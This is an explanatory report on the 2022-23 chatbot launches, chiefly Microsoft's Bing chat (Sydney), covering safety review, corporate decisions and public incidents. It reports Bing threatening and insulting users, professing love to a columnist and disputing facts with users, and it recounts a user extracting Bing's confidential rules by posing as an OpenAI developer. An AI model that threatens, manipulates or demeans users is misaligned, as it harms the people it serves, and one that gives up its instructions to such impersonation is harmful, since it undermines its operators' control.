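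Amodei agreed with Murati that internal testing was not enough. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". But he did not think this justified being the first to release.

Critics compared OpenAI's approach to handing out loaded guns to find out whether people would shoot each other. The damage in the first weeks was much milder, but much of it affected people outside OpenAI. Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, had to ban answers written by ChatGPT because it was receiving so many that looked right but were wrong, and the work of checking them fell to the site rather than to OpenAI.

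A former employee told Kahn that OpenAI had limited access to its image generator, DALL-E 2, for fear of misuse, but quickly reversed this decision when Midjourney and Stability AI released competing products. OpenAI said it widened access only after careful testing gave it confidence in its safety systems. If the former employee is right, ChatGPT was not the first product for which competition led OpenAI to accept more risk.

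### Who knew about the launch

According to a November 2023 article in The Atlantic, which Willison excerpted on his blog, OpenAI released ChatGPT so quietly that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, did not realize it had happened.

The board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI may not have known either. Helen Toner, a former director, said on a podcast in 2024 that OpenAI had given the board no warning about ChatGPT (Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). OpenAI did not dispute this in its reply. It said it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and that an independent review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman in 2023 over product safety concerns.

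Toner repeated the claim in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where she testified that the directors had learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

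Neither witness was neutral. Toner had sat on the board that dismissed Altman, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. Still, their accounts agree on the main point. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so the outcome doesn't show that the witnesses were wrong.

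The innocent explanation is that Altman and his colleagues thought they were releasing a minor demo, which a board would not normally need to discuss. This fits what they have said they expected. But it also means that the board could not weigh the launch's risks beforehand, and that OpenAI's executives badly underestimated how many people those risks would affect.

According to The Atlantic, some OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days. Facebook had needed ten months to reach a million. The ChatGPT figure came from OpenAI and doesn't show how many users came back. Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the attention. He estimated that each interaction cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing, which made the success expensive.

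### Similar positions, different choices

In 2022, Anthropic and OpenAI were both young laboratories that depended on investors and had no search business, and Anthropic's founders had worked on the same models at OpenAI. But OpenAI had about 300 employees, a partnership with Microsoft and much more experience of releasing models to the public. That experience and Microsoft's computing power made a public launch easier for OpenAI, but they don't explain why Amodei saw being first as a danger while Altman, if Reuters is right, rushed to be first.

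A better explanation, which the two companies' market shares would not reveal, is that the two men already disagreed about risk. Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI partly because they thought its leaders weren't careful enough, so the most cautious people had, to some extent, gathered at a separate company.

Market position also changes too slowly to explain some of these decisions. Meta left BlenderBot online in August and withdrew Galactica in November, though it was equally dominant in social media in both months. OpenAI had been considering a March launch, but because of a rumor it ordered one within two weeks. Anthropic had no share of the chatbot market when it decided to withhold Claude, and that hadn't changed when it decided to release it, but a competitor had launched in between.

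A company's position may still affect how much a mistake hurts it. Galactica and ChatGPT, released only 15 days apart, both invented facts, but Meta withdrew its demo and OpenAI became famous. Perhaps the public was less willing to forgive a company with Meta's history. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Meta had advertised Galactica as a tool for science and OpenAI had advertised ChatGPT as an unfinished demo that people could play with.

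Anthropic's decision also makes Google's harder to interpret. Both companies had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022, kept it from the general public, and released one in March 2023, a week apart. Google may well have been protecting its search ads, but the delay alone doesn't prove it, since Anthropic had no search or ad business and waited about as long.

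## Microsoft's decision to launch Bing chat

Microsoft began testing a search chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Before the new Bing came out in February 2023, Sydney had insulted at least one user, who complained on Microsoft's website, and Microsoft's ethicists had objected in writing to a planned chatbot. According to later reporting, OpenAI had also advised Microsoft to slow down. Microsoft launched anyway, and it is hard to establish how much of this had reached the people who made the decision.

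### The complaint from India

*‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. A user named Deepa Gupta wrote that the chatbot Sydney "became rude" when compared to a robot called Sophia. Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, which replied that nobody would listen or care, and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it suggested that Gupta was delusional or paranoid.

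Sydney also defended its factual mistakes. When Gupta cited one of Elon Musk's tweets to correct it about Musk's takeover of Twitter, Sydney called the tweet a fake, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. A second user, who claimed to have had access from December to early January, added more examples to the thread. In one, Sydney told the user "You are human, and I am bot" after listing the ways it was superior.

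Fortune could not confirm that Gupta's screenshots were genuine. But Microsoft has confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, and the replies closely resemble the insults that American users reported eleven weeks later, in February, which a hoaxer would have been unlikely to predict.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, tweeted after the launch that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reported that he later conceded the analysis behind this claim seemed to have missed some cases. His first statement was wrong, but he may well have believed it. The customer service representative who answered Gupta did not seem to know what Sydney was and asked whether the problem involved Bing, so the complaint was unlikely to reach an executive.

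That excuses Parakhin more than it excuses Microsoft. A company tests a chatbot on the public to find out what goes wrong, and Microsoft said that what it learned in India had helped inform its work on the new Bing. Either nobody was collecting complaints from the forum, or somebody was and did not pass them on.

### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

Gupta's complaint should have worried Microsoft more if the version of Sydney that Gupta used in November already ran on GPT-4. The new Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed in March 2023, so the complaint would have been about nearly the same system that Microsoft was about to launch. If Sydney was using an older model, Microsoft's engineers could reasonably have hoped that a better one would behave better.

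In February 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson called Sydney "an old codename for a chat feature based on earlier models". The first tests must have used earlier models, because OpenAI did not finish training GPT-4 until August 2022. But the statement doesn't rule out that Microsoft put GPT-4 into the Indian version later in 2022.

Whether it did so became disputed because of the Deployment Safety Board, the joint body through which Microsoft and OpenAI were supposed to review OpenAI's most capable models. The companies had agreed on levels of capability at which the board would review a model before its first release, or before either company built it into another product. In its response to the British government's 2023 request for AI safety policies, Microsoft wrote that the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that it had used them for several models, including GPT-4. That statement could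 be true even if the board reviewed GPT-4 only after people in India had started using it.

The allegation that Microsoft had skipped the review became public in June 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told *The New York Times* that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and suggested that agreements with OpenAI might be preventing the whistleblowers from saying more.

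Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, gave a fuller account in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about Sam Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt that describes Microsoft testing GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated Altman for *The New Yorker* in April 2026, using internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that OpenAI had advised against the India test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

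Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the *Times* that the India tests did not involve GPT-4, but Madhyamam Online reports that the company confirmed that they did after the *New Yorker* investigation came out. The *New Yorker* article may not have prompted the reversal, since Madhyamam Online was summarizing another publication's work and quotes no statement from Microsoft. Microsoft may have corrected itself soon after the *Times* article in 2024, and a hurried summary of Farrow and Marantz's report two years later could have confused the timing. The reversal matters more than its date, because a company has little reason to admit falsely that its earlier denial was wrong.

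A month later, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team since 2021, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because the companies would need reliable safety procedures as the technology became more powerful. Musk's side wanted to show that OpenAI had neglected safety, so her concession about the size of the risk makes the rest of her testimony more believable.

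There is now strong evidence that Microsoft used GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the board's approval, but this doesn't establish that Gupta was talking to GPT-4. Sydney's confusion about Twitter doesn't identify the model either, because GPT-4's training data ended long before Musk bought the company and an older model would have had the same gap.

Madhyamam Online also reports that the people in India did not know they were using GPT-4. An abusive reply to a user in India was much less likely to appear in an American newspaper than one to a user in the United States. Whether or not Microsoft chose India for this reason, testing there reduced the risk that the public would see the chatbot behave badly, but did not reduce the harm to each user.

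### What OpenAI's board knew

OpenAI's nonprofit board had to rely largely on Altman for information about the joint Deployment Safety Board. In the winter of 2022, he told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found out that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

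The board learned of the test in India by accident. Altman had not mentioned it at a board meeting, and someone told Tasha McCauley, another director, informally afterward. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* that the breach had been "kind of completely ignored".

Whether Altman was hiding the India test from the board depends on what he knew by then. Madhyamam Online reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time, but also that OpenAI had advised against it, so someone at the company must have known that Microsoft was considering it, though perhaps not Altman. Hagey is less forgiving and lists the test among the things he failed to tell the board. The directors who voted to dismiss him in November 2023 had reason to make his silence look deliberate, but TechCrunch counts the test among the warning signs that led to the dismissal, so they evidently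 took it seriously before they had to defend their decision.

The safety review could not stop a launch on its own. Microsoft could release a model to the public, and the other members of the joint board might hear about it afterwards. Because Microsoft ran Bing, it could change the software behind it without any action by OpenAI.

### Objections and warnings

Around May 2022, before GPT-4 existed, ethicists and other Microsoft employees warned in several documents that the technology behind the planned chatbot could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken people's critical thinking and undermine the shared facts that modern society rests on. *The New York Times* described the documents in an April 2023 article, which Picciano excerpted in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*

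These are all harms to third parties, and they would mostly come from a chatbot that wrote convincingly and did as users asked. A chatbot that is hostile to its users is a different problem, and the hostility would make it less useful for spreading disinformation. The ethicists may have mentioned this problem somewhere, but nothing in the published descriptions suggests that they predicted what happened in February. Their warnings show that Microsoft knew the technology could do harm, but not that it knew what was wrong with Sydney.

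*The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged Microsoft earlier that year to slow down and not put an inadequately trained version of its technology into Bing, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* added that OpenAI specifically mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. When TheWrap asked about the report, Microsoft said it didn't comment on rumors or speculation.

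OpenAI was in a good position to advise caution. It had been training GPT-4 to behave better since August 2022 and did not release it under its own name until 14 March 2023, five weeks after the new Bing came out. But the story that it had advised Microsoft to be cautious became public only after Bing had embarrassed both companies, when OpenAI had good reason to want it known. Microsoft's executives could also have discounted the advice because OpenAI was selling ChatGPT, which competed with Bing for users, and stood to gain if Microsoft moved more slowly. They could have doubted OpenAI's judgment about patience too, since it had reportedly rushed out ChatGPT in two weeks, though none of this makes the advice wrong.

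According to Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push*, other people inside Microsoft wanted to delay the launch because they feared that ChatGPT's success would overshadow Bing, and they argued that the company should first learn from how people were using ChatGPT. These concerns had little to do with safety, but a delay would also have given Microsoft time to fix Sydney's hostile replies. The group lost the argument, which was probably hard to win because chief executive Satya Nadella was impatient with the company's research. In December 2022, he asked why Microsoft had a research division at all when OpenAI's 250 people were outdoing its 1,500, TheWrap wrote, citing *The Information*.

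Microsoft already had the idea of a search chatbot when ChatGPT came out, since the India tests and the ethicists' documents both came earlier. Jordi Ribas, who led engineering for Bing, has written that seeing OpenAI's new model in the summer of 2022 inspired his team to build it into search. ChatGPT's success seems to have affected how long Microsoft was willing to spend on testing. The *Times* reported, based on accounts from fifteen current and former employees of Microsoft and Google and on internal documents, that both companies seemed to have become more willing to take risks with their ethical guidelines.

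In March 2023, a month after the launch, Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft, wrote in an internal email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to worry about "things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, and that the difference could be a matter of weeks. The email shows that at least one executive still thought this way after Bing had threatened its users. It came too late to explain the launch, and it doesn't show what Nadella thought in January.

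### What Microsoft hoped to gain

Nadella explained his thinking to investors on 24 January, two weeks before the launch. On Microsoft's *Fiscal Year 2023 Second Quarter Earnings Conference Call* (2023), he said Microsoft intended to be the leader in AI, "knowing that maximum enterprise value gets created during platform shifts". A platform shift is a change in the technology that other products run on, such as the move from companies' own servers to cloud computing. Microsoft had done well from that move but had largely missed the move to smartphones.

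Bing was a very small part of this plan. In his prepared remarks, Nadella discussed cloud computing, Office, security and games at some length but gave Bing one sentence, about its growing share in the United States. He spent much longer on the AI models that Microsoft was selling to businesses. The company also needed good news, because its quarterly revenue had grown by only 2%, customers were cutting back on cloud spending, and advertising had been slightly weaker than expected.

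On launch day, the focus was on search. Amy Hood and Phil Ockenden told investors that companies had spent over half a trillion dollars on digital advertising in 2022 and that search ads made up approximately 40% of that. Microsoft's figure of $2 billion for each point of market share follows directly:

$500 billion × 40% × 1% = $2 billion

One percentage point of the search advertising market, worth $2 billion, equaled about 17% of Microsoft's annual revenue from search and news advertising. Losing that point would reduce Google's search revenue by a little over 1%. A modest success could therefore transform Bing without seriously damaging Google.

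The $2 billion figure is revenue rather than profit, and the chatbot cost more to run than ordinary search. It also refers to a share of advertising money, which Microsoft could not win just by attracting more searches, because Bing doesn't necessarily sell any ads when it writes a poem or a packing list. Ockenden expected the gains to come gradually. And $2 billion was only about 1% of Microsoft's total revenue, so gaining a point or two of search would hardly have justified risking its reputation with business customers. The launch makes more sense if Nadella also wanted those customers to see Microsoft as the leader in AI.

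Hood connected Bing's small share to the speed of the launch. When Mark Murphy of JPMorgan asked how Microsoft would stay ahead once competitors responded to ChatGPT, she answered that being "a newer, a smaller share player" allowed the company to innovate quickly, "continuing to experiment, learn with our users". No one on the call came closer to saying that a challenger can take more risks than an incumbent, but Hood was presenting the small share as an advantage in speed. Investors could naturally infer that mistakes would be less damaging for Bing than for Google, but she did not say so.

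Five analysts asked about costs, advertisers, competition, and where the profits would come from. None asked whether the chatbot was safe or accurate, though Murphy's colleague Doug Anmuth had asked Alphabet about quality and trust five days earlier. Investors seem to have regarded an unreliable chatbot as a problem for Google but not for Microsoft. Hood briefly raised responsible AI herself and referred the analysts to a blog post by Brad Smith, Microsoft's president.

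Nadella was blunter in an interview with The Verge. He hoped that Google would want to show that it could dance, and said, "I want people to know that we made them dance". The remark was partly showmanship, but it means he saw provoking Google as one of the benefits of the launch. The Decoder pointed out at the time that this could push Google into releasing a chatbot before it was ready. Dario Amodei says he held Claude back to avoid setting off this kind of reaction.

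The Decoder concluded that Microsoft had "almost nothing to lose and a lot to gain". This fairly describes its position in search, but leaves out the risk to its other businesses. Microsoft knew from experience how much attention a misbehaving chatbot could attract.

### Tay and the safeguards

Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay in March 2016. Tay imitated the people who talked to it, and some of them deliberately fed it offensive material until it posted racist and sexist messages of its own. Soon afterwards, Nadella said the company wanted to build technology that got "the best of humanity, not the worst", according to Fortune (2023).

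Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, discussed Tay on a podcast released three days after the Bing launch. He said the lesson was that "we need to really get serious about responsible A.I. safety and ethics", not that Microsoft should never try again. The company thought AI might become the most important technology ever, so it had to solve the problems that Tay had exposed. Microsoft's failure with Tay was also reportedly one reason Google kept LaMDA from the public.

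Scott was promoting a new product, but Microsoft had also done safety work. In 2022, its Office of Responsible AI published a 27-page guide to applying the company's AI principles to its products. Smith wrote that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the potential harms of the new Bing's technology, developed ways to measure them and worked to reduce them. Microsoft had a red team attack the system before the launch. It also used simulated conversations, in which a language model plays a hostile user. Simulation lets a company run thousands of test conversations without paying people to hold them, and repeat them whenever engineers change something.

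Microsoft also trained the model on people's preferences. According to a December 2023 *New Yorker* article that relied heavily on Microsoft's side of the story, the model gave two slightly different answers to each question and workers chose the better one, hundreds of thousands of times. This seems to conflict with the *Journal*'s report that Microsoft used an inadequately trained version, but both could be true if Microsoft did this training and OpenAI thought it wasn't enough.

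All of these methods can miss failures that nobody anticipated. A red team looks for the failures it can imagine, and after Tay the easiest ones to imagine were slurs, instructions for violence, and other plainly offensive content. Someone also has to decide what a simulated user will try, so if nobody thinks of having it tell Bing that another robot is better, the simulation won't reveal Bing's angry replies. Training a model on choices between two answers to a question teaches it to answer questions well, but gives little information about how it will behave after an hour of argument. Hate speech filters, which Microsoft also used, would probably not catch "You are irrelevant and doomed", because each word is harmless.

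Bing linked to the sources of its answers, a sensible precaution against invented facts because users willing to make the effort could check them. The links also sent some traffic to the websites that Bing summarized. They did not help with hostile replies, such as calling a user delusional, because those replies had no source to check.

The waitlist made the launch a staged release. It was the most flexible safeguard because Microsoft didn't need to know in advance what would go wrong. But Hood told investors on the first day that Microsoft would open Bing to "millions over the coming weeks", which left little time between stages. Google had limited LaMDA's first public users to three narrow activities. Microsoft put much tighter limits on who could use Bing than on what they could do with it, and at first it didn't limit the length of conversations.

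A waitlist also protects the public better than it protects the company. If only 1% of the eventual users have access, roughly 1% as many people can be harmed. But a single reporter with access can put the chatbot's worst conversation on a front page, and Microsoft wanted reporters to try it.

### A risk accepted or a risk missed

Microsoft deliberately accepted some risk. Yusuf Mehdi, its head of consumer marketing, told Axios that month, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab", and said that a company had to test with people. In *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recalled his comments and objected that this amounts to testing on the public. It wanted products to stay in the lab until companies had fully tested them. Neither side believed the new Bing was free of faults. Microsoft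 had known since at least 2022 that language models invent facts and can spread disinformation, and it included links and filters in the one it released.

It is less clear that Microsoft expected the chatbot to become hostile to users. Scott said after the launch that such things were "impossible to discover in the lab". Ribas wrote that very long chat sessions could confuse the model and lead it to answer in a tone Microsoft had not intended. If long conversations caused the hostility and the testers had mostly held short ones, the company missed the problem.

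The best evidence for this explanation is that Microsoft launched without a limit on the length of conversations. Such a limit is easy to add, as the company showed when it introduced one ten days later, and it would barely have affected people who were using Bing to search. Even a company that expected long conversations to turn hostile, and was willing to take that risk, would have had no good reason to leave the limit out. The omission makes much more sense if nobody in charge thought a limit was necessary.

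Gupta's complaint counts against Scott's explanation, because a member of the public in India, outside any lab, had found the problem and reported it on a Microsoft website before the launch. Sydney also seems to have become rude because Gupta provoked it, and not only because the conversation was long, so testers could perhaps have found the same behavior by being a little ruder. The complaint shows that Microsoft could have known about the problem, but Parakhin's mistaken tweet suggests that his team did not, since an executive who had read the thread would have been foolish to deny publicly that anything like it existed.

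OpenAI's warning is the strongest evidence that Microsoft knew of the risk. If OpenAI told Nadella in January that Bing would produce bizarre replies, he took that risk deliberately. But the reports don't establish who received the warning or how detailed it was. "Bizarre" could describe threats against users or absurd but harmless mistakes, and an executive who expected only harmless mistakes would not have been very alarmed.

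Most likely, Microsoft knowingly accepted that Bing would be wrong and occasionally strange, but seriously underestimated how hostile it could become. Its willingness to accept risk also affected what it knew, because it decided how hard to look for problems. Microsoft could have waited for the Deployment Safety Board before using GPT-4 in India, assigned someone to read the forum posts of people testing Sydney, or taken a few more weeks to have testers argue with it. Each would have delayed the launch slightly or cost a little money, and a company that expected a hostile chatbot to be very expensive would probably have done all three.

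## Bing chat in public and Microsoft's response

The new Bing made its first public mistakes in Microsoft's launch demonstration on 7 February 2023, but they attracted little attention for several days. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, then compared the chatbot's answers with their sources and published the results in *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) on dkb.blog.

In the demonstration, Yusuf Mehdi asked Bing for the main points of a quarterly report from the clothing company Gap. Bing gave an operating margin of 5.9%, a number that appears nowhere in the report. The real margin was 4.6%, or 3.9% after adjustments. Bing also said that Gap expected sales growth "in the low double digits", when Gap had forecast a fall. It made these errors even though it had the report to work from. It then used several more wrong figures to compare Gap with its competitor Lululemon. Brereton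 noted that Microsoft had recorded the demonstration in advance, so someone could have checked the numbers.

Bing's answer also listed a pet vacuum cleaner's 16-foot cord as a drawback, but linked to a page about a cordless model. Brereton first said the cord was made up, then added a note that a corded version existed, so the answer had probably combined details of two products. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company expected mistakes during the preview and needed feedback to fix them (Gordon, 2023, *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*).

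The day after the launch, the news agency AP (2023) asked Bing for the biggest sports event of the past 24 hours. Bing described the Super Bowl, which was still four days away, and gave a final score, the lengths of the field goals and three songs from the halftime show.

### Leaked instructions, threats and a declaration of love

A chatbot like Bing receives written instructions from its maker before a user types anything. The user can't see these instructions, but the model processes them as part of the same text as the user's messages and can't reliably tell which to follow. In a prompt injection attack, a user exploits this by typing something that the model treats as an instruction from its maker.

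Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, got Bing to print a long list of its rules by claiming to be an OpenAI developer and asking for the full "Sydney document". Under these rules, Bing had to keep the name Sydney secret, treat the rules as "confidential and permanent" and be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Willison (2023), in *Bing*, considered the list genuine because several people had extracted nearly the same text by different methods, which would be unlikely if the model were making it up. Jordi Ribas had already confirmed the name to AP, explaining that Microsoft hadn't had time to remove it before the launch.

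Von Hagen posted the rules on Twitter. Five days later he asked Bing what it knew about him, and it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. He published a similar reply on 14 February. In the version Willison reproduced, Bing wrote that its rules were "more important than not harming you" and that it would report him to the authorities if he hacked it again. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* has a third wording, but all three versions call von Hagen a threat. The differences don't make the replies suspicious, because the software picks words partly at random.

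On 16 February the philosopher Seth Lazar posted a recording in which Bing told him, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then deleted its messages. According to My Modern Met, Lazar described this on Twitter as a threat to kill him, but the words TIME quoted don't include a death threat. Bing had no means of carrying out any of its threats.

Some of Bing's arguments with users began with ordinary questions. On 12 February a Reddit user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing answered that the film wasn't out yet because its release date was December 2022. Asked for the date, Bing correctly gave 12 February 2023, but when the user pointed out the contradiction, it claimed that the year was 2022. It suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, wrote "You have not been a good user" and asked for an apology. Willison at first thought the screenshots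 looked like a prank, but decided they were probably real because they resembled so many others.

The conversation that drew the most attention took place on the evening of 14 February, when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, talked to Bing for two hours. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) admitted that he had pushed it on purpose. He introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that people repress, and asked Bing to describe its own and be as unfiltered as possible. Bing wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be alive. When it later wrote about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear access codes, a safety filter seems to have deleted the message.

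After about an hour, Bing said that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with Roose. It told him that he didn't love his wife. Roose tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. Bing gave him sensible advice, then returned to professing its love. The filter did not remove any of this, presumably because such filters aren't designed to catch declarations of love. The *Times* published the column and the full transcript on 16 February.

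WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) reports that Bing complained to Matt O'Brien, the AP's technology reporter, about news coverage of its mistakes, called him ugly and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

### Why Bing behaved this way

Microsoft gave its explanation in a blog post on 15 February, *The new Bing & Edge*. It blamed conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering, and the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone. The post included no measurements to support either explanation. The same day, Kevin Scott told Roose that he didn't know why Bing had declared its love, though he thought the length and range of the conversation might have contributed.

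Length could matter because the model treats the instructions and the conversation as one text to continue. At the user's first question, Microsoft's several hundred words of rules make up nearly all of that text. After two hours of conversation, they are a small part at the beginning. If the conversation has turned into a love story, the most likely continuation is more of the love story. Microsoft did not say that the rules lost influence this way. This is an inference from how language models work, but it fits Roose's transcript, which starts normally and gets stranger.

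The explanation that long conversations made Bing drift from its instructions doesn't fit the threats to von Hagen. The reply that Willison reproduced begins "Hello, this is Bing", and the leaked rules limited that greeting to the start of a conversation, so this was probably Bing's first reply. It also repeats several of the instructions almost word for word, including the phrase "confidential and permanent", so Bing had not drifted from them.

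Bing had searched the web for von Hagen's name before answering and found his tweets about the leak. The model was therefore continuing a text that contained strict orders to protect some rules, followed by evidence that the user had exposed them. In fiction and in news stories about hackers, a text like that often continues with a threat. Web search probably contributed to other outbursts too, since Bing could find more hostile material about itself as reporters wrote more about Sydney. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) gives a timeline in which *Ars Technica* reported the leak on 10 February and, four days later, reported that Bing had reacted badly to being shown that article.

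Microsoft's explanation put more of the responsibility on users than these conversations justify. Its point about tone is plausible, because angry messages on the internet tend to get angry replies and the model learned from text like that. Roose did ask about dark desires, and Bing described some. But he did not ask for a declaration of love, and he spent much of an hour trying to get away from it. The *Avatar* fan stayed fairly polite and even told Bing that their intentions had been good throughout. In both cases, Bing kept matching its own tone, since its earlier replies were part of the text it was continuing.

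All of this could happen with any language model, but ChatGPT had been public for two and a half months without producing anything like the same range of hostile replies. Willison suggested that the difference was in the training. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on people's preferences between its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This changes the model itself, so it can make hostile replies unlikely even in the middle of an argument. A written rule only adds a few words to the model's input, and later text can outweigh them. Willison guessed from the leaked document that Microsoft had relied on written rules instead of feedback training.

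Willison presented this only as a guess. The later report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about inadequate training supports it, but the *New Yorker* account of workers choosing between the model's answers counts against it. Both reports could be right if much of that work came after February or covered mainly short, search-like questions.

Comparing Bing with ChatGPT doesn't isolate the effect of training, because Bing also ran on a newer and more powerful model, could read news about itself, and had instructions to be entertaining. Too little feedback training is still the most plausible reason Bing was so much worse than ChatGPT, but Microsoft has not published the details needed to confirm or rule this out.

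### Limits, but no withdrawal

In a blog post on 15 February, Microsoft described replies that were "not necessarily helpful or in line with our designed tone" and said that most people wouldn't encounter them. The post did not mention threats. Microsoft also reported that 71% of ratings for Bing's AI answers were positive, and thanked the users who had held two-hour conversations. To reduce factual errors, it planned to give the model four times as much source material when people asked for things like figures from financial reports.

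Microsoft became stricter two days later. Its 17 February update, *The new Bing & Edge*, limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the old conversation from the model's input. A bad reply could therefore influence only a few later ones. The session limit could not prevent a threat in the first reply, but Bing also began to refuse many questions with the words "I prefer not to continue this conversation".

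Microsoft said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even that small share amounts to about 1,000 of every 100,000 conversations. Fifty messages make 25 turns, well past the 15 questions at which Microsoft said trouble could begin. Mehdi later told NPR that the problem amounted to "literally a handful of examples" among a million testers, but he could only have been counting the cases that people had reported or published.

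Users asked for longer conversations, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. It raised the daily limit to 100 on 24 February and stopped counting ordinary searches toward it, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). The session limit rose to 8 turns in early March, as Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reported.

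On 8 March, Mehdi announced limits of 10 turns per session and 120 per day in a tweet quoted by Digital Trends (2023). The limits rose to 15 and 150 in mid-March, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* (2023), and to 20 and 200 by the end of the month, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

Six weeks after blaming conversations of 15 or more questions for Bing's problems, Microsoft was allowing 20. It must have thought it had made long conversations safer in some way other than limiting their length. Mehdi credited "steady progress" by the engineers without explaining what they had changed. Visible changes included a setting that let users choose between creative, balanced and precise replies, and a counter that showed how close a conversation was to its limit.

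Microsoft never took the chatbot offline. *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, an online discussion from the time, includes a comment from someone outside the industry who had been sure Microsoft would withdraw Bing within 24 hours of its threats to von Hagen. That had some precedent: Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day in 2016, and Meta had withdrawn Galactica on its third day. But Tay learned from its users and posted in public, so pranksters could spoil it for everyone. Most Bing conversations were private, and starting a new one removed the effects of the last. Microsoft could remove most of the danger with a turn limit and still have a product that answered search questions.

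Microsoft kept widening access. By 15 February it had testers in more than 169 countries, and by the end of the month or soon afterwards it had a million testers. On 4 May, 86 days after the launch, it dropped the waitlist and opened Bing chat to anyone with a Microsoft account. In the announcement, Microsoft (2023) called "learning in the open" part of a responsible approach. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had told NPR that Microsoft clearly had not released the chatbot responsibly, given how many people it would interact with. Mehdi said the company had no regrets.

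### What it cost and what it gained

Investors reacted much more strongly to Google's mistakes than to Microsoft's. On 8 February, after Reuters pointed out a factual error in an advertisement for Bard, Alphabet's shares fell from $108 to around $99 (Fortune, 2023), a drop of about 8% that removed around $100 billion from the company's value. The Day wrote that Microsoft's shares had "soared" at the launch, and Gordon's article about the errors in the Bing demonstration reports no comparable fall. Microsoft's search and news advertising brought in only about an eighth of $100 billion each year, so investors could have written off Bing completely without taking that much off Microsoft's value.

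Microsoft's user figures are hard to interpret. In early March, Microsoft's *The New Bing and Edge* announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily active users, with "a little bit of a boost" from more than a million people in the preview. The 100 million included everyone who used ordinary Bing search, and Microsoft did not say how many daily users Bing had before the launch. About a third of the preview's users were new to Bing. If the preview had a million users, the chatbot had brought in about 330,000 people, or a third of one percent of Bing's daily users. Mehdi acknowledged in the same post that Bing was still a "low, single digit share player".

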